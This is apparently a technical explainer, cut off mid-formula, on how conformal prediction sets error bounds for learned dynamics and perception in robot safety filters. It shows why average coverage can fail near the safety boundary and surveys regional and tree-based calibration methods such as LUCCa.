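# Error bounds that hold on average but fail near the safety boundary: conformal calibration of learned dynamics and perception in robot safety filters

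## What an average error bound promises a safety filter

A safety filter checks each action a robot plans and replaces it when the predicted outcome comes too close to an unsafe state. The prediction comes from a model, often learned from data, that is never exactly right. Engineers therefore widen the filter's margin by an error bound, a number or set meant to contain the difference between the truth and what the model predicts or a camera system perceives. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets this bound from recorded errors so that it holds for a chosen share of cases, such as 90%, however poor the model.

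The bound's 90% coverage is an average over the states the robot visits, and most of those are harmless, with open floor, moderate speed and nothing nearby. If the model's errors are larger in the few states where the robot is moving fast or is near an obstacle, the bound can fail in most of those states and still hold 90% of the time overall. Those few states are also where the width of the margin determines whether the robot hits something.

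### The filter and its margin

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) breaks a safety filter into three parts. The fallback policy is a controller that can keep the robot safe. The monitor checks whether the task controller's proposed action would preserve safety, and the intervention scheme overrides the action if it would not. All three parts refer to a safe set, a set of states that the robot can stay within indefinitely under some choice of controls.

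The edge of the largest such set is the safety boundary, and it lies short of the obstacle. Wang and colleagues' running example is a small car on a race track. It drives at up to 1.5 m/s and can change its speed by at most 1 m/s each second, so from top speed it needs about 1.1 m to slow to a crawl. If the car is half a metre from a wall and heading straight at it at top speed, it is still on the track but has already crossed the safety boundary, because no braking or steering can prevent the crash.

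Some safety filters leave the task controller alone until the robot reaches the safety boundary and then switch to the fallback. Others use a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the robot may approach unsafe states, and solve a small optimisation problem in every control cycle to find the permitted action closest to the one the task controller proposes. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed a predictive safety filter, which searches in each cycle for a backup plan several steps long. The plan must begin with an action as close as possible to the proposed one, respect every constraint and end in a set of states already known to be safe. If no such plan exists, the robot continues with the backup plan from an earlier cycle. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) points out that the filter is independent of the control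 policy in all these designs, so the proposed actions can come from a reinforcement-learning algorithm or a human driver.

The checks are only as good as the model behind them. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore surround the predicted path with a tube that should contain the true path with a chosen probability, and tighten the constraints to leave room for it. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) applies the same idea to a robot that has to estimate its own state. Let l(x) be the clearance at state x, negative in a collision, let x̂ be the estimated state, and let E be the set of errors that the bound allows. In place of l(x̂), the filter uses

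min over ε in E of l(x̂ + ε),

the worst clearance consistent with the bound. If E is a ball of radius q and l measures the distance to an obstacle, this amounts to inflating the obstacle by q. As long as the true error lies in E, the true clearance is at least as large as the tightened one. If the true error lies outside E, which is called a miss, the calculation says nothing about the true clearance.

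A bound can also apply to the monitor. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses a learned safety value, roughly the smallest clearance the robot will have if it acts as safely as it can from now on. The fallback takes over once the lower end of the bound on that value reaches zero. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) tightens the constraints of a planner whose model works on camera images. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds among a filter's requirements besides correct optimisation. Conformal prediction is one way to justify those bounds.

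### From recorded errors to a bound

Robotics work mostly uses split conformal prediction, so called because it splits the data between training and calibration. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the procedure in essentially these steps:

1. Train the model on one part of the data, then leave it unchanged.
2. On each of n held-out cases, the calibration data, compute a score: a single number that measures how wrong the prediction was, with larger meaning worse. For a position forecast this can be the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
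3. Choose a tolerated miss rate α, such as 0.1. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.
4. Use q as the error bound for every new prediction.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the n calibration cases and the new case are equally likely in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption. If all n+1 scores are sorted from smallest to largest, and for simplicity no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n+1 places. The value q is the k-th smallest calibration score, where k is the rounded-up number in step 3. If the new score is in one of the lowest k places, at most k−1 calibration scores lie below it, so q lies above it and the bound holds. If the new score is in a higher place, at least k calibration scores lie below it, including q, and the bound fails.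 The bound therefore holds with probability k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α because k was rounded up.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, for example, q is the 90th smallest error and the probability is exactly 90/100. With nine cases, q is the largest error. With eight, q would have to be the ninth smallest of eight errors, which doesn't exist, so the only valid bound is infinite. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which applies the method to a robot that balances on a ball, states the condition for a finite bound as α ≥ 1/(n+1). Its score is the distance between an obstacle's true and forecast positions, and it computes a separate q for each step of the forecast.

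The argument does not depend on the quality of the model or the shape of the error distribution, since a bad model simply produces large scores and a wide bound. It uses only the ranks of the scores, so it does not account for the states in which the errors occurred. If no scores are tied, the coverage, meaning the probability that the error bound contains the true error, exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1). The bound is therefore about as narrow as the average guarantee allows, with little spare width to protect a difficult state.

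### What the probability averages over

The 90% is a probability over the draw of both the calibration data and the new case, so the coverage from a particular calibration set can be higher or lower. For independent cases without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this coverage follows a Beta distribution with mean 1−α and variance α(1−α)/(n+2), provided (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about three percentage points, so a robot may well run with 87% coverage on a nominal 90% bound. With 999 cases, it is about one point. More calibration data reduces this variation but does not even out coverage between different kinds of state.

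The guarantee also covers only one prediction, while a robot makes thousands. *Safe-Ballbot* covers a forecast of N steps by calibrating each step to a miss rate of α/N, which widens every bound. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates that over 1,000 steps, with two safety conditions and a total risk of 2%, each bound may miss only once in 100,000 cases. However, 2,000 calibration cases cannot support a miss rate below about one in 2,000. In any case, *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) points out that successive states of one run are not exchangeable, because each state depends on the one before it.

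Coverage also does not limit how large a miss can be. A conformal set contains a future sample with the stated probability, but *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that the set may still be far from the full set of states the robot could reach. The true state can also fall outside the predicted set and still be safe, so a filter that keeps the whole set clear of obstacles will usually have fewer collisions than misses, by a margin that depends on where the misses occur.

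A single coverage figure is too coarse to answer that question. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration* (Marques and Berenson, 2024) calibrates models of how a robot moves and distinguishes three guarantees. Here X is the robot's current state and chosen action, Y is the next state, and C(X) is the set that the error bound defines around the prediction.

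- Marginal coverage: P(Y in C(X)) ≥ 1−α, averaged over all states drawn from the calibration distribution. Split conformal prediction gives this.
- Regional coverage: P(Y in C(X) | X in region k) ≥ 1−α for every region k of a fixed partition, such as "near a wall" and "elsewhere".
- State-conditional coverage: P(Y in C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1−α for every single x.

A filter acts in one state at a time, so its designer would like state-conditional coverage. For continuous states, no method can provide this without further assumptions unless its bounds are too wide to be useful. Regional coverage is stronger than average coverage but weaker than state-conditional coverage.

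A short identity connects the average to the regions. If region k contains a share p_k of the states and the bound misses at a rate m_k there, then

overall miss rate = p_1 m_1 + p_2 m_2 + … + p_K m_K.

Marginal coverage keeps the left-hand side at or below α. No term on the right can be negative, so each product p_k m_k is at most α as well, and

m_k ≤ min(1, α/p_k).

Marginal coverage guarantees only that the error bound's failure rate within a region is at most α divided by the region's share of all states. With α = 0.1, the bound can fail up to 20% of the time in a region that holds half of all states, and up to 50% of the time in one that holds a fifth. In a region that holds 10% or less, it can fail every time without violating the guarantee.

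### A braking car

In an invented example, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, a small car drives around a hall and a learned model predicts where the car will be after braking. In 4% of its steps the car is fast and near a wall. The prediction errors along the direction of travel are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 10 cm in ordinary steps and 46 cm in the fast near-wall steps. Split conformal prediction with α = 0.1 and plenty of calibration data gives one bound of about 18 cm for all steps.

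| | Share of steps | Standard deviation of error | Miss rate with the 18 cm bound | Bound needed for 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steps | 96% | 10 cm | 7.5% | 16 cm |
| Fast, near a wall | 4% | 46 cm | 70% | 76 cm |
| All steps | 100% | | 10% | 18 cm |

In a log of 1,000 steps, we would expect about 72 misses among the 960 ordinary steps and 28 among the 40 near the wall. An engineer who checks only the total would find 100 misses, which matches the specified rate of 10%.

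Suppose the filter lets the car continue towards a wall as long as the predicted stopping point is at least 18 cm short of it. If the predicted gap is exactly 18 cm, the car touches the wall whenever it overshoots by more than that. Errors in both directions are equally likely, so half of the 70% of errors larger than 18 cm are overshoots, and the car makes contact in about 35% of such stops. With a 76 cm margin, it would make contact in 5%. In the middle of the hall, with several metres of clearance, the filter would allow the same actions whether the bound was 18 cm, 76 cm or zero. Almost all the steps in the average are ones where the bound doesn't affect what the car does.

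The near-wall errors have almost no influence on the bound. Even if they were all infinitely large, the 90% bound would rise only from about 18 to 19 cm, because near-wall steps would account for 4 of the 10 percentage points allowed to exceed the bound, leaving 6 for ordinary steps.

Raising the overall coverage alone could bring the near-wall miss rate down to at most 10%. By the inequality above, this requires α/0.04 to be at most 0.1, so α = 0.004 and the overall coverage is 99.6%. The single bound is then about 76 cm everywhere. This protects the car at the wall but keeps it out of every corridor narrower than a metre and a half, even though 16 cm would be enough in ordinary steps. Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, describe the same problem for camera-guided robots, where a single bound restricts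 movement needlessly when the risk is low and can still be too small close to the safety boundary.

### Why errors grow near the safety boundary

The example matters because there are physical reasons to expect large errors more often beside a wall than in the open. A car goes roughly where its wheels point until its tyres reach their limit of grip. Marques and Berenson note that a model without slip may be adequate for slow driving on dry pavement but not at high speed or on a slippery surface. Emergency braking needs the most grip, and it happens when the car is moving fast and something is in the way. Marques and Berenson make a similar point about quadrotors, small helicopters with four rotors. A model that works well in free flight can be inaccurate near the ground or a wall, where the surface disturbs the air that the rotors push away.

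Sensors have similar problems. A camera that moves sideways at 3 m/s with its shutter open for a hundredth of a second travels 3 cm during the exposure. An object 5 m away shifts by about a third of a degree, and one half a metre away by more than three degrees, so the nearest obstacles are the most blurred. Glass and polished metal can cause errors in LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A pulse may glance off such a surface, strike a second one and return late, which makes the first surface appear further away than it is. When a robot drives close alongside a wall, its LiDAR also scans much of the wall at shallow angles, at which less light comes straight back.

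In some tasks, the safety boundary is by definition where perception fails. The robots that Suganda and Hu simulate use a camera to follow a leader, and safety means keeping the leader in view. As the leader nears the edge of the image, perception errors grow and very large ones become more common. A moderate error there is enough to make the filter certify a state as safe when the leader has left the image.

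Such states are also scarce in the data, because a competent controller avoids driving fast near walls and a working filter turns the robot back before it gets into trouble. Collecting the missing cases deliberately risks damaging the hardware, and *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) notes that labelled examples of unsafe behaviour are expensive to collect on physical systems. The model therefore has few examples to learn from, and Huriot and colleagues expect learned safety values to be less accurate in regions that the training data represent poorly. These regions also contribute few scores to the calibration, so their larger errors hardly change the bound. Marques and Berenson warn that a marginal bound can severely under-cover parts of the state space that are rare in the calibration data.

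### When the average is enough

Marginal coverage is still a useful guarantee despite these limits. It holds for small calibration sets and for models that nobody can analyse, and in two situations it is all a designer needs.

One possibility is that the errors are about equally large everywhere. Angelopoulos and colleagues observe that if the scores have similar distributions in every group, separate bounds for each group would be nearly the same, and a single bound may already come close to covering each group at the desired rate. If the braking car's errors had a standard deviation of 10 cm near the wall too, they would exceed a single 16 cm bound on 10% of steps, both there and elsewhere. Whether a given robot's errors are this uniform has to be tested, and its overall coverage is not enough to tell.

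The other is that every miss does the same harm. If a miss in region k does harm c_k on average, the expected harm per step is the sum of p_k m_k c_k over the regions. When the harms are equal, this sum is the harm of one miss times the overall miss rate, regardless of how the misses are distributed over the regions. The assumption holds for a sorting arm that drops one parcel per miss, whichever bin it is reaching into, but not for the braking car. Of the car's 100 expected misses in 1,000 steps, the 72 in ordinary steps cause at most a small correction, while about 14 of the 28 near the wall are overshoots, any of which can end in a collision.

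## Why coverage at every state is out of reach, and what coverage by region costs

The designer of the braking car wants state-conditional coverage, a guarantee that holds in each near-wall state regardless of what happens in the middle of the hall. The average guarantee requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed, but statisticians have known since 2012 that state-conditional coverage is impossible without one.

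### The impossibility theorem

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) restates the theorem, which Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved, roughly as follows. Suppose a method computes error bounds from n calibration cases and has state-conditional coverage for every distribution of states and outcomes. Then its bound has infinite expected width at almost every state that has probability zero on its own. If position and speed vary continuously, this means almost every state the robot can be in. The theorem covers all methods, conformal or not, and any number of calibration cases. It holds even when the robot's errors are small and regular, because the method must also have this coverage for distributions in which they are not.

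Intuitively, when states are continuous, no calibration case has exactly the same state as the new case, so the calibration data contain no information about the spread of outcomes at that state (Lee and Ren, 2025, *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*).

The proof turns this intuition into a number. Take one exact state x₀, say 1.2 m from the wall at 1.4 m/s, and imagine two halls. In the first, the car brakes as its log suggests. The second is identical except that a car braking from exactly x₀ may stop anywhere along a line of length L, with every point equally likely. The chance that a calibration run includes exactly x₀ is zero. Logs from the two halls therefore have the same distribution, and so do the bounds that any method computes from them. In the second hall, the bound contains the stopping point with a probability equal to the share of the line it covers,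 so state-conditional coverage requires

expected length of C(x₀) ≥ (1−α) L.

Since the method cannot distinguish the two halls, the same inequality holds in the first hall. If L is 20 m and α = 0.1, the bound at x₀ must cover at least 18 m on average. If nothing limits where the car could end up, L can be arbitrarily large and the bound's expected length is infinite. A guarantee for every distribution must also hold in the second hall, even though that hall is physically absurd.

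Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, derive the theorem from older results. They treat a prediction set as the candidate outcomes that a statistical test does not reject. Coverage then means that the test rejects the true outcome with probability at most α, and a narrow set means that it rejects most of the others. A theorem that Kraft published in 1955 and credited to Le Cam limits a valid test's probability of detecting an alternative to α plus a distance between the distributions that the test has to tell apart. Here that distance is zero, because changing the outcomes at a single state does not change the distribution of the log. The test therefore rejects a randomly chosen stopping point with probability at most α. Tibshirani and his co-authors point out that a method would do just as well if it ignored the data and returned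 the whole hall with probability 1−α and the empty set otherwise. Such a method satisfies state-conditional coverage exactly but is useless to a safety filter.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not apply to states that have positive probability. A robot arm that always grasps from one of five fixed poses can have a separate guarantee for each pose, given enough data. Rounding a continuous state to a fine grid does not have the same effect. If a grid cell has probability p, the chance that any of n calibration cases falls in it is at most np, and the comparison of the two halls gives an expected length of at least (1−α−np)L. With α = 0.1, 1,000 calibration cases and a cell that the robot visits once in a million steps, the bound must still cover at least 89.9% of the hall on average.

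A second option is to assume that errors change gradually between neighbouring states, which excludes the second hall. Nearby calibration cases then carry information about x₀. Barber and colleagues describe work, including Lei and Wasserman's, that achieves state-conditional coverage under this assumption as the number of cases tends to infinity and the neighbourhoods shrink. Methods that weight calibration errors by similarity to the current state rely on the same idea. But this limit result does not give the coverage for the 500 or 5,000 cases a robot has. To work that out, the designer would need to know how quickly the errors can change. The assumption is also doubtful in some of the states that matter most. Tyre grip can drop abruptly at the edge of a wet patch, and a camera's error can jump when the leader goes out of view.

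A designer can also assume a specific error model. Tibshirani and colleagues show that the textbook interval for linear regression has exact coverage at every state if outcomes depend linearly on the inputs and the noise is normal with the same variance everywhere. The impossibility therefore comes from assuming nothing about the distribution. But this model would be a poor choice for the braking car, because it assumes equal variance, and the designer's problem is that the car's errors have a standard deviation of 10 cm in one place and 46 cm in another.

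### Coverage on every set above a minimum size

Barber and colleagues tried a weaker target that still needs no assumptions. Choose a minimum probability δ and require

P(Y in C(X) | X in A) ≥ 1−α for every set A of states with P(X in A) ≥ δ.

The guarantee doesn't require anyone to choose the sets in advance. With δ = 0.02, it covers every group that makes up at least 2% of all steps, including the fast steps near a wall and the steps on wet floor. Setting δ = 1 gives marginal coverage, and letting δ shrink to zero gives state-conditional coverage.

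Any method with marginal coverage 1−αδ meets this target, because the miss rate in a set is at most the overall miss rate divided by the set's share of all states. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, αδ is 0.002, so the designer has to run split conformal prediction at the 99.8% level, which gives a single bound of about 90 cm for the braking car.

This looks like a crude solution, but in general little better is possible. Let L(1−a) now stand for the smallest average width that a bound with marginal coverage 1−a could have if its designer knew the true distribution. For continuous states, it follows from Barber and colleagues' main theorem that any method meeting the δ target has an average width of at least

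(1−α) · L(1−αδ).

With α = 0.1, any method that meets the target can therefore give bounds at most 10% narrower than the ideal 99.8% bound, which may be wider near the wall than elsewhere. For the braking car, the ideal bound would extend about 35 cm to either side of the prediction on average, so no such method can average less than about 31 cm. Separate 90% bounds for ordinary and near-wall steps would average 19 cm.

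The extra width is necessary because the sets are arbitrary. The 2% could be scattered states that have nothing in common except that the model is wrong in them. No finite log can rule this out, so the method has to allow for all its misses falling in such a set.

A natural response is to restrict the sets, for example to balls, which contain all states within some distance of a centre. Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a collection of sets by its VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the collection can pick out every possible subset. For balls in d-dimensional space, it is d+1. With n logged examples, restricting the sets gains nothing if the collection can pick out every subset of almost any 2n+2 points, at least for methods whose guarantee covers all exchangeable data. A greyscale camera image of 64 by 64 pixels is a point in 4,096 dimensions, so balls of similar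 raw images have a VC dimension of 4,097. With a log of 2,000 images, the threshold is 4,002, so restricting the sets to balls gains nothing.

For simpler collections, the paper gives a working method that computes a separate error quantile for every sufficiently large set and, in each state, uses the largest quantile among the sets containing that state. The resulting bound is close to the narrowest possible of its kind if the collection's VC dimension is well below δn/(log n)². For 10,000 cases and δ = 0.02, that expression is only about 2.4, which is less than the VC dimension of balls in a plane, 3. Ignoring an unspecified constant, near-optimal width therefore requires far longer logs than most robots have. The theory does not cover VC dimensions between the two thresholds.

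### Limiting how uneven the misses are

Lee and Ren take a different approach. They consider the miss rate as a function m(x) of the state and limit the size of the whole function:

(E[m(X)^k])^(1/k) ≤ α.

For k = 1, the left-hand side is the average miss rate, so the condition is marginal coverage. As k grows, the left-hand side approaches the largest miss rate at any state, so the condition approaches coverage at every state, which is out of reach. Values of k in between penalise uneven miss rates. For the braking car's 18 cm bound, whose miss rates are 7.5% and 70%, the left-hand side for k = 2 is √(0.96 × 0.075² + 0.04 × 0.70²), or about 0.16. The bound therefore fails the condition at α = 0.1, even though its average miss rate is 10%.

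This condition gives a small region only limited protection. If a region contains a share p of all states, its miss rate is at most α/p^(1/k). For the near-wall steps, with p = 0.04, that limit is 50% for k = 2 and 29% for k = 3. A single bound of 31 cm would satisfy the condition for k = 2 and still fail in half of the near-wall steps.

The condition on m(x) itself is also hard to guarantee beyond k = 1, because estimating the square of a miss rate takes two outcomes from the same state and a log normally has one. Lee and Ren therefore control a local miss rate, averaged over a neighbourhood of states. In outline, their procedure for k = 2 is:

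1. Divide the calibration cases into pairs and draw a random neighbourhood for each pair.
2. For a trial value of the bound, find the pairs with both cases inside their neighbourhood, and count how many of these pairs have two misses. The chance that two independent cases from one neighbourhood both miss is the square of its local miss rate.
3. Choose the smallest bound for which the share of double misses, with a small correction for the finite sample, is at most α².

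Lee and Ren's full version weights cases by closeness instead of counting them as inside or outside. Its guarantee requires no assumption about the error distribution. In easy simulated settings, where an ordinary conformal bound already had even coverage, the new bound was about as narrow as the ordinary one. Lee and Ren also tested it on measurements of abalone, but not on robots.

The procedure needs a lot of data for rare regions. If each neighbourhood contains 4% of all states, both cases of a pair fall inside with probability 0.04², or once in 625 pairs. For α = 0.1, the permitted share of double misses is 1%, and the correction adds one double miss to the count, so a finite bound needs at least 100 pairs inside their neighbourhoods. That requires about 62,500 pairs, or 125,000 calibration cases. The result also doesn't identify which neighbourhoods have high miss rates. For α = 0.1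 and k = 2, the probability that a randomly drawn neighbourhood has a local miss rate of 20% or more is at most (0.1/0.2)², or a quarter, and the fast near-wall states could all belong to that quarter.

### A separate bound for each region

If the designer can name the dangerous region in advance, a much simpler method works. The designer fixes a partition of the states, sorts the calibration cases by region and runs split conformal prediction separately in each. Given that a new case lies in region k, it is exchangeable with the calibration cases from that region, so the ranking argument applies without change. This gives regional coverage of 1−α for any distribution. The braking car would have a bound of about 16 cm in the open and 76 cm when moving fast near a wall.

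Coverage by region requires enough calibration cases in every region. The condition for a finite bound, α ≥ 1/(n+1), now applies to the n cases in each region, so each region needs at least (1−α)/α cases, which is 9 for α = 0.1, 99 for α = 0.01 and 999 for α = 0.001. At exactly these counts, the bound equals the largest calibration error in the region, so a single outlier can determine it.

Fast steps near the wall make up 4% of the braking car's steps, so collecting 9 of them takes about 225 steps of ordinary driving, collecting 99 takes about 2,500, and collecting 999 takes about 25,000. This assumes the steps are independent. Ten successive readings from one hard stop are closer to one case than to ten, so a careful designer would count stops rather than steps.

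For a single bound covering all states, the same formula gives a minimum of 499 cases at the 99.8% level that the δ target required, and these can come from anywhere in the log. Partitioning allows a narrow bound in open space but requires data from the places where the robot rarely goes.

### How coverage varies with the calibration set

Nine cases are enough to make the near-wall bound finite but not dependable, because the coverage from one calibration set that small can be far below 90%. The variation in coverage within each region follows the same Beta distribution as for a single bound, with n as the number of cases in that region.

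*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) connects this distribution to Wilks's classical work on tolerance regions. Replacing each score with the share of the region's error distribution that lies below it turns the scores into n independent random numbers, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The bound's coverage is the k-th smallest of these numbers, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, so it follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. With 129 cases and α = 0.1, k is 117 and the coverage follows Beta(117, 13), which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points.

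| Calibration cases in the region | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% | Steps of driving needed if the region holds 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.0 points | 23% | 225 |
| 29 | 5.4 points | 17% | 725 |
| 129 | 2.6 points | 4% | 3,225 |
| 999 | 0.9 points | below 0.01% | 24,975 |

With nine cases, there is even a 13% chance that the coverage is below 80%, which is twice the intended miss rate.

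A designer may want to be 95% confident that their particular calibration set gives at least the nominal coverage, 1−α. Using the largest calibration error in the region as the bound requires the fewest cases. The bound's coverage falls below 1−α only if all n errors lie below the true (1−α) quantile, which happens with probability (1−α)ⁿ. Reducing that probability to 5% takes 29 cases for 90% coverage, 299 for 99% and 2,995 for 99.9%, about three times the minimum needed for a finite bound.

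A looser formula shows how slowly more data help. According to *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023), with confidence 1−η the miss rate of a split conformal bound is at most

α + √(log(1/η) / (2n)).

For 129 cases and 95% confidence, the second term is about 11 percentage points, so the formula is more pessimistic than the Beta distribution. But it correctly implies that halving the possible shortfall takes four times as many cases.

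Duchi, in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025), sharpens this bound. He shows that for a single threshold the coverage stays within about √(α(1−α)/n) of the target, up to a constant factor, which is a clear improvement when α is small. He then extends the analysis to groups of states that may overlap, such as "fast" and "near a wall", using a bound that he fits to the calibration scores by quantile regression. For d groups and n calibration cases in total, the leading term of the possible excess miss rate in a group G is proportional to

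√( α · d · log n / (n · P(X in G)) ).

The product n · P(X in G) is the expected number of calibration cases in the group. A group four times rarer therefore has twice the possible excess, and adding groups increases the possible excess for all of them. Duchi combines this result with an earlier lower bound to argue that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method that sets a threshold on the score in this way can have a better two-sided guarantee.

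Duchi's experiment used an image classifier with 100 classes and 10,000 calibration images. He compared coverage on slices of the test data, each containing the 20% of images at one end of a random direction. Coverage varied substantially more from slice to slice with a single threshold than with the fitted one, which stayed close to the 90% target. However, the fitted threshold covered slightly too little overall. Duchi traces this to a downward bias that seems to grow with √(d/n), so it is worst when there are many groups and few cases. Using a slightly higher quantile corrects the bias for a single threshold, but for one that varies with the state, he leaves open how to correct it without losing the guarantee for groups. Full conformal prediction, which repeats the fit for each candidate outcome, covered slightly too much. It was also about 8,000 times slower in this experiment, which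 is probably too slow for a filter that has to decide many times a second.

### The trouble with finer regions

Coverage within a region is still an average, so a designer has good reason to want small regions. Suppose one near-wall step in ten is beside glass, where the LiDAR is unreliable. A 90% guarantee for the near-wall region would still hold if the bound failed at every step beside glass. Giving glass its own region fixes this, but that region has only a tenth of the near-wall cases, or 0.4% of the log. Collecting nine cases there takes about 2,250 steps of driving, and collecting 129 takes over 32,000.

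A regular grid quickly requires an unmanageable number of cases. Dividing two position coordinates, speed and heading into ten intervals each gives 10,000 cells. Even if the robot visited every cell equally often, finite 90% bounds in all of them would need at least 90,000 cases, and 99% bounds would need at least 990,000. Cells near the safety boundary are usually among the least visited, so they would be among the last to get a finite bound.

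The variation between calibration sets also matters more when there are many regions. With 129 cases in each of 50 regions, each region has a 4% chance of coverage below 85%. We would therefore expect about two such regions on a typical robot, but we cannot tell which ones from the calibration data alone.

A designer could collect the missing calibration data by driving the robot into the rare states on purpose, but near the safety boundary this can cause the accidents that the filter should prevent. When the braking car's filter used the 18 cm margin, about 35% of the closest stops it allowed ended with the car hitting the wall. Collecting 129 calibration cases at that distance would therefore cause about 45 collisions, and collecting 999 would cause about 350.

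The car could instead brake in open space towards a wall that exists only in software. This is safe and measures the errors from speed and tyre grip. But a virtual wall doesn't reflect laser pulses or blur in a camera image, and it doesn't push back the air from a quadrotor's rotors. The calibration data would lack errors with these causes, so new cases beside a real wall would not be exchangeable with that data.

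## A robot on slippery floor: error bounds calibrated by region

Calibrating each region separately requires choosing the regions, and a regular grid quickly has more cells than the data can fill. One alternative is to draw the regions from the recorded errors, so that a new region begins where the model's accuracy changes. Marques and Berenson did this in LUCCa (Local Uncertainty Conformal Calibration), which they tested in 2024 on a simulated robot that drives over a floor with slippery patches. Marques and Berenson (2026) then presented a successor, OCULAR, in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*. OCULAR recognises the patches from camera images, so it can set bounds on a map with no recorded errors. Their experiments also include a single global bound as a baseline for measuring the gain from regional calibration.

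### A model that is wrong in places

The robot is a double integrator, a point that moves in a plane and whose controls set its acceleration. Its state consists of a position p and a velocity v, with two coordinates each, and its action a is an acceleration of up to 0.9 m/s² along each axis. In most of the experiments a step lasts Δt = 0.05 s, and the simulator updates the state by

new p = p + c (Δt v + ½ Δt² a) + noise,

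new v = v + c Δt a + noise.

The factor c is 1 on ordinary floor and 1.3 on slippery patches, but the model uses c = 1 everywhere. On ordinary floor, its only error is therefore random noise of known size. On a patch, the error also depends on the robot's speed. At 1.8 m/s along one axis, the model predicts that the robot will travel 9 cm in the next step, but the robot travels 11.7 cm. If the robot is standing still and not accelerating, the prediction is as accurate on a patch as on ordinary floor.

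The robot needs the same distance to stop on the patches as on ordinary floor, whereas a vehicle on real ice needs more. On the patches, the robot moves and responds 30% faster than the model expects, so full braking from velocity v takes v/(1.3a) seconds at an average speed of 1.3v/2, which gives a stopping distance of v²/(2a). The experiments therefore test a model that is wrong in some places, but not a loss of grip during braking.

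### Drawing regions from errors

Both methods find their regions with LOCART, which Cabezas, Otto and colleagues (2024), in *Regression Trees for Fast and Adaptive Prediction Intervals*, proposed for prediction problems in general. It relies on a regression tree, a model that splits data again and again at thresholds such as "speed along x above 1.2 m/s". The tree chooses each split so that the values on either side vary as little as possible around their own average. The groups that remain at the end are called leaves. For LUCCa, the procedure is:

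1. Compute the score of every held-out transition, where a transition is a state, an action and the state that followed.
2. Divide the transitions at random into two sets.
3. On the first set, grow a tree that predicts the score from position, velocity and action.
4. Sort the second set into the leaves of this tree and run split conformal prediction separately in each leaf.

The second set is not used to grow the tree, so the leaves do not depend on it. The ranking argument therefore applies within every leaf and gives coverage in each region. If the same transitions were used both to grow the tree and to calibrate the bounds, the leaves would already be fitted to those transitions' errors, and the argument would fail. Cabezas and colleagues report good results in their experiments without splitting the data, but their proof requires the split. LUCCa lets the user choose the split ratio.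 Marques and Berenson found that if the first set is too small, the regions may not match the places where the model is wrong.

A tree can need less data than a grid. Cabezas and colleagues prove that the coarsest partition that gives every state its ideal bound groups all states whose errors have the same distribution, however far apart the states are. If errors depended on speed but not on heading, this partition would ignore heading, whereas a grid would multiply its cells by the number of heading intervals. A tree only approximates this partition. It splits at thresholds on single coordinates, so two icy patches at opposite ends of a hall usually end up in different leaves, each of which needs its own data.

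The splitting rule also has a weakness for safety work, because it compares average scores while the bound depends on the largest ones. If the model's average error is the same in two areas but the error is occasionally very large in one of them, the tree may not separate them. In a simulated example by Cabezas and colleagues, the average error was constant and the tails varied, and their tree still adapted well, but the splitting rule does not ensure this.

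They also point out that the bound can fit poorly near the edge of a leaf, because a state there gets the same bound as one in the middle, even if its errors resemble those in the neighboring leaf. Their remedy, Loforest, averages the bounds from many trees, which smooths the jumps between leaves. It performed well in their experiments, but averaging valid bounds does not preserve the conformal guarantee.

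LOCART approaches state-conditional coverage only as the amount of data grows without limit, and only if each leaf keeps many data points while shrinking enough that its error quantile matches the quantile at every state inside it. Marques and Berenson do not claim this limiting result for OCULAR.

### From a quantile to an ellipsoid

The robot's model predicts a normal distribution for the next state, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. LUCCa scores the true next state y by its Mahalanobis distance from this prediction,

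r = √((y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)),

which measures the error in units of the predicted spread. An error of 1 cm gives a high score in a direction where the model expects deviations of a millimetre, and a low one where it expects 5 cm. Unlike a plain distance, this score produces an ellipsoid that is narrow in directions where the model expects little variation.

If the model is right, r² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the state has coordinates. For the robot's four coordinates, the 90% quantile χ² is about 7.78, so the model's own 90% region contains all states with r up to 2.79. Conformal calibration replaces 2.79 with q, the error quantile of the leaf. To pass this on to a planner that works with normal distributions, LUCCa multiplies the covariance by

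ξ = q²/χ².

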